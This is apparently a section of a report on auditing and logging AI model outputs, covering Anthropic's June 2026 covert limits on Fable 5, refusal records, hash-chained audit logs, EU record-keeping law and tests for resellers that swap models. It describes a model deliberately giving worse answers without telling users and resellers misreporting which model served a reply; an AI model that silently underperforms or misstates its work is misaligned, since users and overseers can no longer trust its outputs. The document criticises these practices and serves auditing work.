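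### Answers that Anthropic altered in June 2026

For three days in June, one of Fable 5's rules was impossible for users to detect from a reply. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with a 319-page system card, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the relevant passage the next day. In it, Anthropic announced measures against requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models. The examples were systems for the main stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

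For these requests Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user wouldn't be told. Anthropic listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt; using steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour; or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. An output record would have shown the right model name, no refusal and no fallback. If Anthropic used fine-tuning, the model name would also not have identified all the weights used.

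News reports disagree about which requests this affected. WinBuzzer described altered answers to suspected distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The original passage contradicts both. It lists distillation among the areas where interventions were visible, and it states that for frontier development Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic's statement to Wired, quoted in a second post by Willison (2026), and the revised system card's list of changes also refer to safeguards for frontier LLM development. Rerouting to Opus 4.8 came later, as a correction, which may be why the accounts got mixed up.

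Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have altered at least 30% of the answers they received. Companies that build AI models probably send far more than average, so the real proportion was likely lower.

Anthropic argued that it should hide the measures because people can probe visible ones. Someone whose request is refused can reword it until it passes, and each attempt reveals a little more about the filter's boundary. A visible filter therefore has to withstand deliberate attack, and building one takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden filter more narrowly, release the model sooner and interrupt fewer legitimate users by mistake.

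Researchers objected that honest users aren't told when the safeguard is limiting the model either. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on openly published models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of his own. A researcher who asked for help with a training system and got poor code could have blamed the model, the question or themselves, and published a low score for Fable 5 without knowing that the safeguard had caused it.

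Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Making the safeguard visible doesn't resolve that complaint, and Willison wrote that he would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic told Fortune on 10 June that it would make the safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". The next day it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. It acknowledged that users might see more mistaken blocks while it refined the classifiers. The researchers have the better argument about records. A hidden safeguard casts doubt on every answer in its subject area, because nobody outside the company can tell which answers it changed. Anyone who still has Fable 5's advice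 on training systems from that week should mark the policy profile as uncertain.

Companies publish documents about how they train their models to behave, but a measure added while the model runs can override that training. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes from the episode that companies should take guarantees about what they apply at that stage as seriously as those documents.

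The episode also shows why an insurer should keep dated copies of its provider's documents. Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card on 11 June. In the revised version, it acknowledges that an earlier version described different safeguards, but the earlier wording survives because people like Willison had quoted it.

### The reason for a refusal

When Fable 5 went on sale, a response from a fallback model didn't include the category of rule that had blocked the original request. Anthropic promised on 11 June to add the category within days, and the `trigger` entry described earlier now records it. Logs from before the change lack the category, and the only way to recover it is to resend the request, which works only if the filter still behaves as it did then.

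In the current format, some refusals have no named category, and a sticky turn has no fallback block to hold a reason. Even a complete entry gives only a broad label such as "bio" or "cyber", and omits the classifier's version, score and threshold. The insurer could learn that a biology rule stopped its request, but not whether last month's rule would have stopped it too.

A missing category can also make cost estimates too low. If a classifier stops a request before any output, Anthropic charges for the request if the category was biology, distillation or frontier LLM development, but not if it was cybersecurity. UK AISI's program still treats the category as unavailable after a fallback, so it leaves out the charge.

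### New biology rules under the same name

Fable 5 was released with a filter that blocked almost every biology question. In August, Anthropic replaced the filter but kept the model's name. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff rewrote the rules separating permitted from restricted content, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

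Suppose the insurer also sells travel cover and uses Fable 5, with fallback on, to summarise medical claims. In July the biology filter stopped 200 of every 1,000 files, and an Opus model summarised those. If the insurer's files followed Anthropic's average, only 30 of those 200 would fall back after the update, and Fable 5 would summarise the other 170. An error rate measured in July would no longer describe the service, even though the insurer had sent the same model name and instructions throughout. The serving model in each output record would show the shift, but the insurer would need the date and Anthropic's announcement to explain it.

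The August change is fairly easy to interpret because Anthropic announced a new filter but no new model. In September, it released Fable 5.1 with both new weights and new safeguards, and the cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer mistaken blocks. A customer whose results improved that week couldn't tell from the results alone whether the new weights or the new safeguards were responsible.

The date of the August change also depends on where the customer bought the model. Anthropic's help page gives 6 August for its own apps and platform, and says that Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud would follow, but gives no dates for them. If one of the insurer's offices used Anthropic directly and another used Amazon Bedrock, the same medical file could have gone through the new filter in one office and the old filter in the other on the same day.

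## Writing the record and keeping it intact

The insurer can find out next spring which filter checked a medical file in August only if somebody noted the platform and the date when the model ran. Organisations often have these facts, but scattered across too many places. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Its investigators need to know which model version was running, with which prompt templates, and who had approved it. In many companies they would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, software build logs, configuration files and email threads.

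### One letter, field by field

Suppose three model calls lie behind the insurer's reply to the burst-pipe claim. The first reads the repair invoice, the second drafts the decision, and the third turns the decision into a letter telling the policyholder to expect £4,200. The insurer's software could save this record of the third call:

| Field | Value for this letter | Question it helps to answer |
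|---|---|---|
| Record ID | R-1003 | Which entry is this? |
| Time | 24 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Did the letter come before or after a known change? |
| Claim and caller | Claim 58112; letter program, started by handler 27 | Whose claim was it, and who made the request? |
| Platform and response ID | Anthropic's own API; the ID from the reply | Where should the provider look in its own logs? |
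| Requested model | `claude-fable-5` | What did the insurer ask for? |
| Serving model and attempts | `claude-fable-5`; one attempt | Which model wrote the text? |
| Request settings | At most 1,000 tokens; fallback to `claude-opus-4-8` allowed | Could a setting have shortened or diverted the reply? |
| Stop reason | Normal end | Is the letter complete? |
| Policy profile | `ef2d127d-fcbcf165-7902699b` | Which of the insurer's own rules applied? |
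| Gateway rules | Revision 41, enforced | What could the gateway have changed or blocked? |
| Provider's filters | Unknown; public notices saved the same day | What had the provider disclosed about its rules? |
| Inputs | Output of R-1002; letter template 12; a digest of each | What did the model have to work from? |
| Output | Full text and its digest | What exactly did the model write? |
| Checks | Privacy filter scored 2; no human review | What did anyone check before the letter went out? |
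| Use | Posted at 11:05 | What did the insurer do with it? |

Some of these fields are useful mainly when something goes wrong. The response ID lets the provider's staff find the reply without searching by time. The stop reason shows whether a short letter is complete or was cut off by the length limit. The software should record "no human review" explicitly, because a blank could also mean that somebody read the letter but nobody logged it.

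The inputs matter most in this case. The third model received the draft decision and a template but not the policy, so it could not have detected the £500 excess. Anyone investigating the mistake has to go back to R-1002.

When the insurer discovers the mistake in November, it should leave R-1003 unchanged and add a new record that refers to the old one and gives the correct sum. The old record is the evidence that the policyholder read a letter promising £4,200.

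### When one output feeds the next call

The three calls form a short chain of inputs and outputs:

| Record | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| R-1001 | Repair invoice, photographs | "Burst pipe, repair cost £4,200" |
| R-1002 | Output of R-1001, the policy | "Approve the claim, pay £4,200" |
| R-1003 | Output of R-1002, letter template 12 | The letter |

An investigator who works backwards from the letter finds that the first model read the invoice correctly and that the second model was given the policy, including the page with the excess. The mistake was therefore made at the step recorded in R-1002. If the policy had been missing from that record's inputs, the software that assembled the file would have been at fault.

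The links are just as useful for tracing from a record to the letters that depended on it. Suppose the provider announces that the model behind R-1001 misread images for three days, as happened with the image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September. The insurer can list every record from that model on those days and follow the links to the letters that depended on them. Without the links, it would have to recheck every letter from the period.

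Each link should include a digest of the text as well as the record's ID. If a claims handler corrects the draft before the third call, the digest of R-1003's input won't match the digest of R-1002's output. The mismatch shows that the text changed between the two calls, and the handler's edit then needs its own record.

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, provides a general vocabulary for such links. It describes a thing's history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a document, and the standard defines an activity as something that happens over time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In these terms, the letter *wasGeneratedBy* the third model call, which *used* the draft decision and *wasAssociatedWith* the insurer's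 letter program. The letter also *wasDerivedFrom* the draft decision.

These links show that the second model received the policy, but not how the policy affected its answer, which limits their use in assigning blame. Ojewale and colleagues likewise note that audit trails in general show the order of events without showing that one event caused another.

### Existing formats and the missing standard

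The insurer can use PROV to connect records, but PROV has no ready-made fields for a language model's version or filters. OpenTelemetry's logging format comes closest to supplying them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a *span*, the record of one timed operation, in this case a single call to a model.

The design by Ojewale and colleagues covers a longer period than either, from the choice of training data to incidents after release, and records human decisions in the same log as technical events. Every event has the same core fields: an event ID, a time, the system and actor involved, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A free-form `details` field holds the rest. A manager who approves a new version creates an Approval event that gives a reason, and one who permits an exception creates a RiskWaiver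 event that lists the exception's conditions.

| What the insurer wants to record | OpenTelemetry | W3C's PROV | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and serving model | A field for each | No dedicated field | One `model_id` |
| Sampling settings and seed | Dedicated fields | No dedicated field | Free-form details |
| Instructions, inputs and reply | Optional, off by default | As linked entities | Hashes, with an optional short preview |
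| Filters and thresholds | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | Events for configuration changes and triggered filters |
| Which output fed which call | Conversation ID and parent operation | Its main purpose | Shared identifiers |
| Who approved the system | No dedicated field | As an agent | Approval, waiver and attestation events |
| Protection against edits | None | None | Hash chain |

OpenTelemetry makes messages and system instructions opt-in because they may contain sensitive information, and it advises against saving tool definitions by default because they can be long. These defaults are sensible for engineers monitoring response times, but for the burst-pipe claim the log would include the model's name and the number of tokens without the letter or the instruction to deduct the excess. The insurer would have to turn on the fields for messages and system instructions to record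 both.

A log of lifecycle events doesn't record which model answered a particular request. It can show that the insurer deployed Fable 5 on 1 September and changed nothing until October. An investigator would infer that Fable 5 wrote the letter of the 24th, but that would be wrong if the request fell back to Opus 4.8. The software that Ojewale and colleagues published logs individual requests as well as lifecycle events, with hashes and response times, but the insurer would still need to add the serving model from each reply.

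None of these formats is a settled standard for records of single outputs. In the review introduced earlier, Chaturvedi and colleagues rate ordinary logging as a mature practice but output-level provenance as "emerging", with no standardised schema. They use "output-level provenance" to mean a record, for each output, of the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration and uncertainty. The insurer's record above has no uncertainty score, and getting one might mean asking the model the same question several times and comparing the replies.

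Their search of the literature ended in March 2026, so it may have missed newer proposals. OpenTelemetry still marks its generative AI fields as "Development", meaning they can change, and has since moved them to a separate repository. An insurer that adopts the format should therefore save the format's version with each record, because a program written in 2028 may otherwise misread a field from 2026.

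### Chaining the records together

A complete record is of little use in a dispute if the insurer could have rewritten it the day before. As explained at the start, storing a digest beside each record doesn't prevent this. A *hash chain* makes such an edit harder to hide by including each record's digest in the calculation of the next one:

h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1) || record_i)

Here h_i is the digest stored with record i, and the two bars mean "joined end to end". The first record has no predecessor, so it needs an agreed starting value. Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS".

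A small example that can be checked by hand shows how the chain works. It has three records, each reduced to the amount it approves. In place of SHA-256, it uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous result by 7, adds the new amount, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from 0. The first record approves £4,200, and dividing 4,200 by 97 leaves 29. The second approves £310, and dividing 7 × 29 + 310 = 513 by 97 leaves 28. The third approves £950, and dividing 7 × 28 + 950 = 1,146 by 97 leaves 79.

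Suppose a manager changes £4,200 to £3,700 in the first record, to make it look as if the payment program, not the model, got the sum wrong. A checker who recalculates the first result gets 14, but the log has 29. If the manager replaces the 29 with 14, the second result no longer fits, because 7 × 14 + 310 leaves 20 and the log has 28. Removing the second record doesn't work either, because the third result would then have to follow from 29, and 7 × 29 + 950 leaves 86, but the log has 79.

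But the manager can also recalculate everything:

| Record | Sum approved | Original result | Result after a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,200, changed to £3,700 | 29 | 14 |
| 2 | £310 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | £950 | 79 | 23 |

The rewritten chain passes every check because the calculation uses no secret. A real chain of SHA-256 digests has the same weakness, and a computer can rewrite thousands of records in moments. SHA-256 does fix a flaw in the toy rule, which gives the same result for £4,103 and £4,200.

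Cutting off the end of the log is even simpler. If the manager deletes the third record, the first two still have the correct results, 29 and 28. A chain on its own can reveal that a record is missing from the middle, but not that one is missing from the end. Ojewale and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log.

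The remedy is to send the latest result to someone the manager can't influence. Suppose the insurer's software sends "record 3: 79" to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor would notice the rewrite, because record 3 now has the result 23, and the deletion, because record 3 is missing. The auditor receives only a digest and learns nothing about the claims. Records written since the last evening can still be changed without the auditor noticing, which is a reason to send results hourly if the payments are large. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping or public transparency services for this purpose, as well as storage that doesn't allow overwriting.

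The program that runs the model also shouldn't be able to edit its own log. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes an open-source recorder he built for AI agents, which saves each run as a folder of files and then seals it. The recorder treats that folder as untrusted once the agent has run, because an agent that can write files could have planted something there. Since a recent release, the seal has also covered the file names. If it covered only the contents, somebody could swap the names of two photographs without breaking the seal, and the record would attach the wrong ceiling to the claim.

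A chain preserves whatever the software wrote, including vague entries. The sample record that Ojewale and colleagues publish registers a public dataset of film reviews, lists its version as "latest" and its licence as "unknown", and seals both entries with a SHA-256 digest. Five years later, a reader could be confident that nobody had altered the version entry but still not know which version "latest" referred to.

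### Explaining, recomputing and replaying

A company might mean several things when it promises its auditor that it can "reproduce" any letter. *Explaining* an output means establishing from the record which model, inputs, rules and people produced it. *Recomputing* means repeating the steps that followed the saved reply, such as adding up payments or counting errors, using that same reply. *Replaying* means sending the original request to the model again to see whether it returns the same text.

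Replaying is the least dependable of these, even for an insurer that knows the exact model version and can still buy it, because models normally pick each token partly at random. Some providers accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

Rounding is one reason for the caution. Computers round the results of arithmetic on fractions, so the order of additions can matter. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A busy server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a difference that small can decide between them. Each later token depends on the text before it, so whole paragraphs may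 then differ.

The systems around the model change too. The provider may have retrained a filter or changed its routing. If the drafting model looks up the policy in a live database, a replay in November will read the version the customer renewed in October, perhaps with a new excess. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls running a past request again "a new experiment, not a reproduction", which is a good way to treat the result. If the insurer replays R-1002 fifty times and the model misses the excess in 20 of them, the insurer has learned something about how the model behaves now, but not what happened on 24 September.

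NovaFabric has several replay modes for different purposes. In its "mocked" mode, the recorder supplies the tool results it saved the first time and stops with an error if the new run departs from the old one. The insurer could use this mode to check whether its own software still handles a case the same way. The report is the developer's description of his own product and contains no new measurements.

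If a model's reply is saved word for word, results can be recomputed from it however much the model has changed. *Generation, Not Selection* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026), a paper on computer access rules, illustrates this. The researchers asked several language models to propose rules for who may open which resource, based on a log of permitted and refused requests. An ordinary program then discarded every proposal that would have allowed a refused request, and chose a small set from the rest. The researchers had no API access, so they typed their questions into consumer chat websites on 13 August 2026. Those services don't let users fix a model version, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

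The researchers did store every reply verbatim and publish it with their code. In one run, Claude Opus 5 proposed 22 rules over two rounds. The program discarded 7 as unsafe and covered all the permitted requests with 9 of the remaining 15. Anyone can run the program on the saved replies to check those counts. They could also apply a stricter filter to all 22 proposals, which would be impossible if the researchers had kept only the final 9.

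The saved replies don't show whether Opus 5 would propose equally good rules on another day. They also contain nothing about speed or cost, which Kumar and colleagues say they couldn't measure by hand and chose not to estimate. For the insurer, the equivalent archive is the full text of each draft and the version of the payment program that processed it. With those, it can work out in November how many September drafts didn't account for an excess, and the total overpayment, without sending the model anything.

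### Privacy, storage and missing records

Word-for-word records contain what the policyholder sent, including photographs of their home and perhaps their bank details. Each copy is another place this information could be stolen from. It also lets more staff read the claim, since engineers use logs to fix faults. Ojewale and colleagues recommend putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main log and keeping the full text in a separate store with tighter access, where every viewing is logged. They also warn against using such logs as a pretext for watching workers. The insurer's record names handler 27, and a manager could easily use a year of those entries to rank handlers against each other.

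Removing personal details from what the model reads can make its work worse. When Kumar and colleagues replaced descriptive names with meaningless codes, the share of the correct rules the model recovered fell from 100% to 33% on one test case but stayed at 78% on another. They ran each condition only once per case, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The insurer can avoid this harm by masking only the copy that engineers see.

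Deleting old records conflicts with the hash chain. If the chain includes the letter's full text and the insurer later erases that text, a checker can't recalculate the digest, and a lawful deletion looks like tampering. The usual solution is to put only a digest of the letter in the chain and keep the text elsewhere, so the insurer can delete the text without changing the chain. A digest can reveal a short or standard letter, as it revealed the filter threshold earlier, so the software should add a long random number to the text before hashing it and delete that number together with the text. The chain then still proves that a letter existed, but nobody can use it to recover the text.

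Most insurers can afford the storage itself. An insurer that handles 1,000 claims a day, each with five 3-megabyte photographs, would store 15 gigabytes of photographs a day, or about 2.7 terabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary disk. At 50 kilobytes of text per claim, the prompts and letters would add only about 9 gigabytes. If two of the model calls use the photographs, the software should save them once and refer to them by digest, because saving them twice would double the space they take up.

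Keeping everything for six years would take about 33 terabytes. The insurer may want to keep at least the text that long, because the Limitation Act 1980 generally gives people in England six years to sue over a contract. If the insurer deleted the log after six months, it would be gone before many disputes began. But a data breach could expose six years of household photographs, so the insurer might reasonably delete the photographs earlier and keep the letters.

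Logging can also slow a system down, and it can fail. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent keep working if the recorder has an error. That is the right choice for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but at the insurer a payment could go out with no record. The payment program should confirm that the record exists before it sends £4,200.

### Record-keeping law and standards

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal duties for record-keeping, and they apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law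 sets a different period. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each duty covers only logs that the party controls, so the insurer would not have to keep a record of filters that only Anthropic can see. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents those rules already require.

None of the three articles mentions a model version. Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Annex IV requires providers to state the system's version in its technical documentation, but that documentation describes the product rather than a single output. A cautious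 provider will probably include versions in its logs anyway, because a log without them would be a poor tool for identifying a substantial modification.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and Chaturvedi and colleagues still describe them as in force since then. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not drafting decisions on burst pipes, so even an insurer in the EU could probably run this system without any logging duty under Article 12.

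The technical standards are unfinished too. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft standard 24970 on logging by AI systems, went to a vote of national standards bodies between November 2025 and February 2026. It lists events that should trigger a log entry, including user requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks, model drift and human interventions, and separates required from recommended information. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running.

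*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and that neither it nor its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, was finished. A later ISO/IEC catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still lists 24970 as a final draft. The European standard matters more for the AI Act. Its drafters intend it for harmonisation under the Act, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Once the EU formally cites a harmonised standard, regulators presume that a product following it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

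FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, added a section on generative AI to its yearly report on its examiners' findings. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) suggests that monitoring may include storing logs of prompts and outputs and "tracking which model version was used and when". Firms "may want to consider" this, so a broker does not break a rule just by ignoring the suggestion. But FINRA's existing rules on supervision, record-keeping and communications apply whatever technology a firm uses.

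## Testing from outside whether the named model is being served

The record of the burst-pipe letter gives `claude-fable-5` as the serving model only because the reply contained that name. If the insurer had used a reseller instead of dealing directly with Anthropic, the reseller's software could have put the same name on a reply from any model. The insurer can test for this by sending its own questions and studying the answers, since models differ in how they answer even simple questions.

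### An audit of unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 using their own account credentials, and don't disclose where they send the requests. They attract customers who want a lower price or are in countries where the official service isn't sold.

To find such services, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Ninety-two of the projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs, which led them to more papers and resellers, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They found 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services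 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

The researchers tested three of these resellers, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses that each answer requests for one model). Between September and December 2025, they put benchmark questions to the resellers and the official APIs, running every test three times. They also used LLMmap, an identification tool that sends questions that different models tend to answer differently, converts the answers into numbers, and looks for the nearest match among the models it has on file.

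LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the one named. Three more matched the named model, but at more than 1.25 times the distance measured for the official API. One reseller charged 9% above the official price for GPT-4o-mini, and its answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Across the endpoints, price didn't predict how much accuracy a customer would lose.

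The largest gap in performance was 47.21 percentage points, on questions from a medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. An identity check alone would not have revealed the problem, because LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money, but they couldn't confirm this.

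Some of the 11 mismatches may be mistakes. In two cases LLMmap matched a "mini" model to a larger model in the same range, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. LLMmap matched two other endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, which has only 9 billion parameters, yet these endpoints scored just 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can sometimes score about as well as the real model on standard tests. It seems at least as likely that the resellers served a stronger model and GLM-4-9B was the closest match among LLMmap's reference models.

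The researchers also tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had built, three of which served the model they named. LLMmap reported a swap where there was none in 3% of trials and missed a real one in 5%. At the 3% rate, testing 24 endpoints with no swap would produce about one false alarm, so some of these resellers are very likely substituting models, even if several of the names are wrong. The researchers don't extend the finding to the 14 services they didn't test.

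### Comparing two sets of answers

LLMmap needs a file of known models. It is simpler to ask whether two endpoints answer alike, whatever models they are running. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) framed this question as a standard statistical two-sample test, and most later work builds on that paper or competes with it.

Suppose the insurer sends "Name a colour, in one word" five times to Anthropic's own API, the reference, and five times to a reseller's. The reference answers "blue" every time, while the reseller's answers "blue" once and "red" four times. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single odd answer would mean little, and the test compares the two sets as a whole.

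It does this with a distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Here two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they aren't. All the reference answers match each other, so the first average is 1. Among the reseller's answers, 17 of the 25 pairings match, counting each answer's pairing with itself, which gives 0.68. Between the two sets, 5 of the 25 pairings match, which gives 0.2. The distance is 1 + 0.68 − 0.4 = 1.28, whereas two identical sets would have a distance of 0. (Gao and colleagues leave out the self-pairings, which changes the distance but not the conclusion here.)

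To judge whether a distance of 1.28 is large, the insurer shuffles the endpoint labels on the answers. If both endpoints run the same model, every way of splitting the ten answers between them is equally likely. There are 252 ways to split six blues and four reds into two groups of five. Only 12 put all the reds in one group, which is needed to reach a distance of 1.28. The *p-value*, the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one, is therefore 12/252, or 0.048. This is just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the insurer would conclude that the endpoints behave differently. If the reseller had returned two blues and three reds, the p-value would have been 42/252, or 0.17, and the insurer could not have drawn a conclusion. Real samples allow far too many shuffles to list, so a program tries perhaps a thousand at random.

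Real answers are also longer than one word. Gao and colleagues compare longer texts by counting the positions where two texts have the same token or character. They asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each. On models they had altered themselves, by compressing the weights or adding a watermark, the test's median *power* (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

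They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the reference themselves, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its answers varied less than the reference's, which a sampling setting could cause without a change of model. The size of the distance doesn't settle whether the model was different either, although Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company.

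### Watching one service over time

A customer who buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI has no endpoint more trustworthy than the service itself to use as a reference, but can compare the service with its own past behavior. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Stability Monitor, a program that does this. It sends 800 short requests, drawn from a fixed set of prompts, and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. Together, these lists form the service's fingerprint. Every few hours the program takes a new fingerprint, measures its energy distance (a close relative of MMD) from the first one, and shuffles the labels as above.

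Leshin and colleagues tested the program on a model they hosted themselves. They took a fingerprint every hour and made one change at a time:

| What they changed | Example | When the program detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | Next fingerprint |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | Next fingerprint |
| Software that runs the model | vLLM to Transformers | Next fingerprint |
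| Precision of the weights | 16-bit to 8-bit | Next fingerprint |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18th fingerprint |

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most likely words. At 800 requests per fingerprint, detecting that small change took 14,400 requests and most of a day.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated daily, would raise at least one false alarm in 79% of 30-day months if the days were independent. Stability Monitor avoids this by adding up the evidence from successive fingerprints with a method designed for repeated checks. It reports a change when the total crosses a threshold, then takes the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

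An alarm still doesn't mean the provider changed the model. In the table, replacing the software that ran the model was enough to trigger one. In December 2025 the program flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, and Parasail's staff confirmed they had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every fingerprint of the Kimi K2 model at another host, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm, while none did at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker.

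How sensitive a test should be depends on what the customer is worried about. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting changes from fingerprinting, which identifies a model and often tries to ignore small variations. An insurer relying on the error rate from its 2,000 old claims should want to know about any change, including new software. If it suspects a reseller of fraud, it needs a test that reacts to a new model but not to new software, which is much harder to build.

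### When an honest provider fails the test

Suppose a reseller serves the right model but adds a system prompt, such as "Be brief and polite". The prompt changes the answers, so a test that compares them with the official API will show a difference. The customer might then cancel the contract or call a lawyer, even though the reseller may be entitled to add the prompt. Before running any test, the insurer should set aside replies that disclose that a fallback model answered, because answers from Opus 4.8 in a sample from Fable 5 would look like a swap.

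In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests wrongly flag a genuine model when it is used with coding agents. They ran the genuine Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations taken from its documentation and common practice, varying the sampling settings, system prompt, precision and whether reasoning was on. They then applied six published tests that compare a service with the model's default configuration. Every test wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration, and three, including Model Equality Testing, did so in every audit with reasoning off.

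Collecting more data made the problem worse. When Lu and colleagues used their own measurements to compare services with only the default configuration, the average false-accusation rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. A larger sample makes it clearer that the answers come from a different distribution, so in a sense the test is right. But the test responds to the settings as well as the model, and the customer wanted to know about the model.

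One way round this is to measure something that settings affect less. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks at which tool a model chooses when several would do equally well. For example, a prompt might ask the model to send an email and offer tools named after Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The researchers keep the tool descriptions equally long and shuffle their order, so that the choice reflects habits the model acquired in training. They send 50 requests for each of 20 such situations. As in the colour example, they count how often the model makes each choice, then use a label-shuffling test to compare the counts with the reference.

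In tests on 36 open models, AgentProv, Model Equality Testing and a rank-based test all told the two models apart in each of the 630 possible pairs. AgentProv's main advantage is that it makes fewer false accusations. It wrongly rejected 7% of honest services with added system prompts, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 53% for the rank-based test.

Lu and colleagues got much worse results from AgentProv, which wrongly flagged 20% of honest coding services in their trials, even in the default configuration. They had rebuilt it from the paper's description for a kind of service it wasn't designed for, and they were promoting a rival method. Even so, a customer shouldn't assume that the 7% will hold for another service without first trying the test there on a model known to be genuine.

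### Allowing for honest settings

Honest services vary, and two recent methods account for this variation in the test. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does so by scoring how improbable each reply is under a local copy of the claimed model, compared with what that copy would typically write. The method therefore can't be used to test closed models such as Fable 5, whose weights only the provider has.

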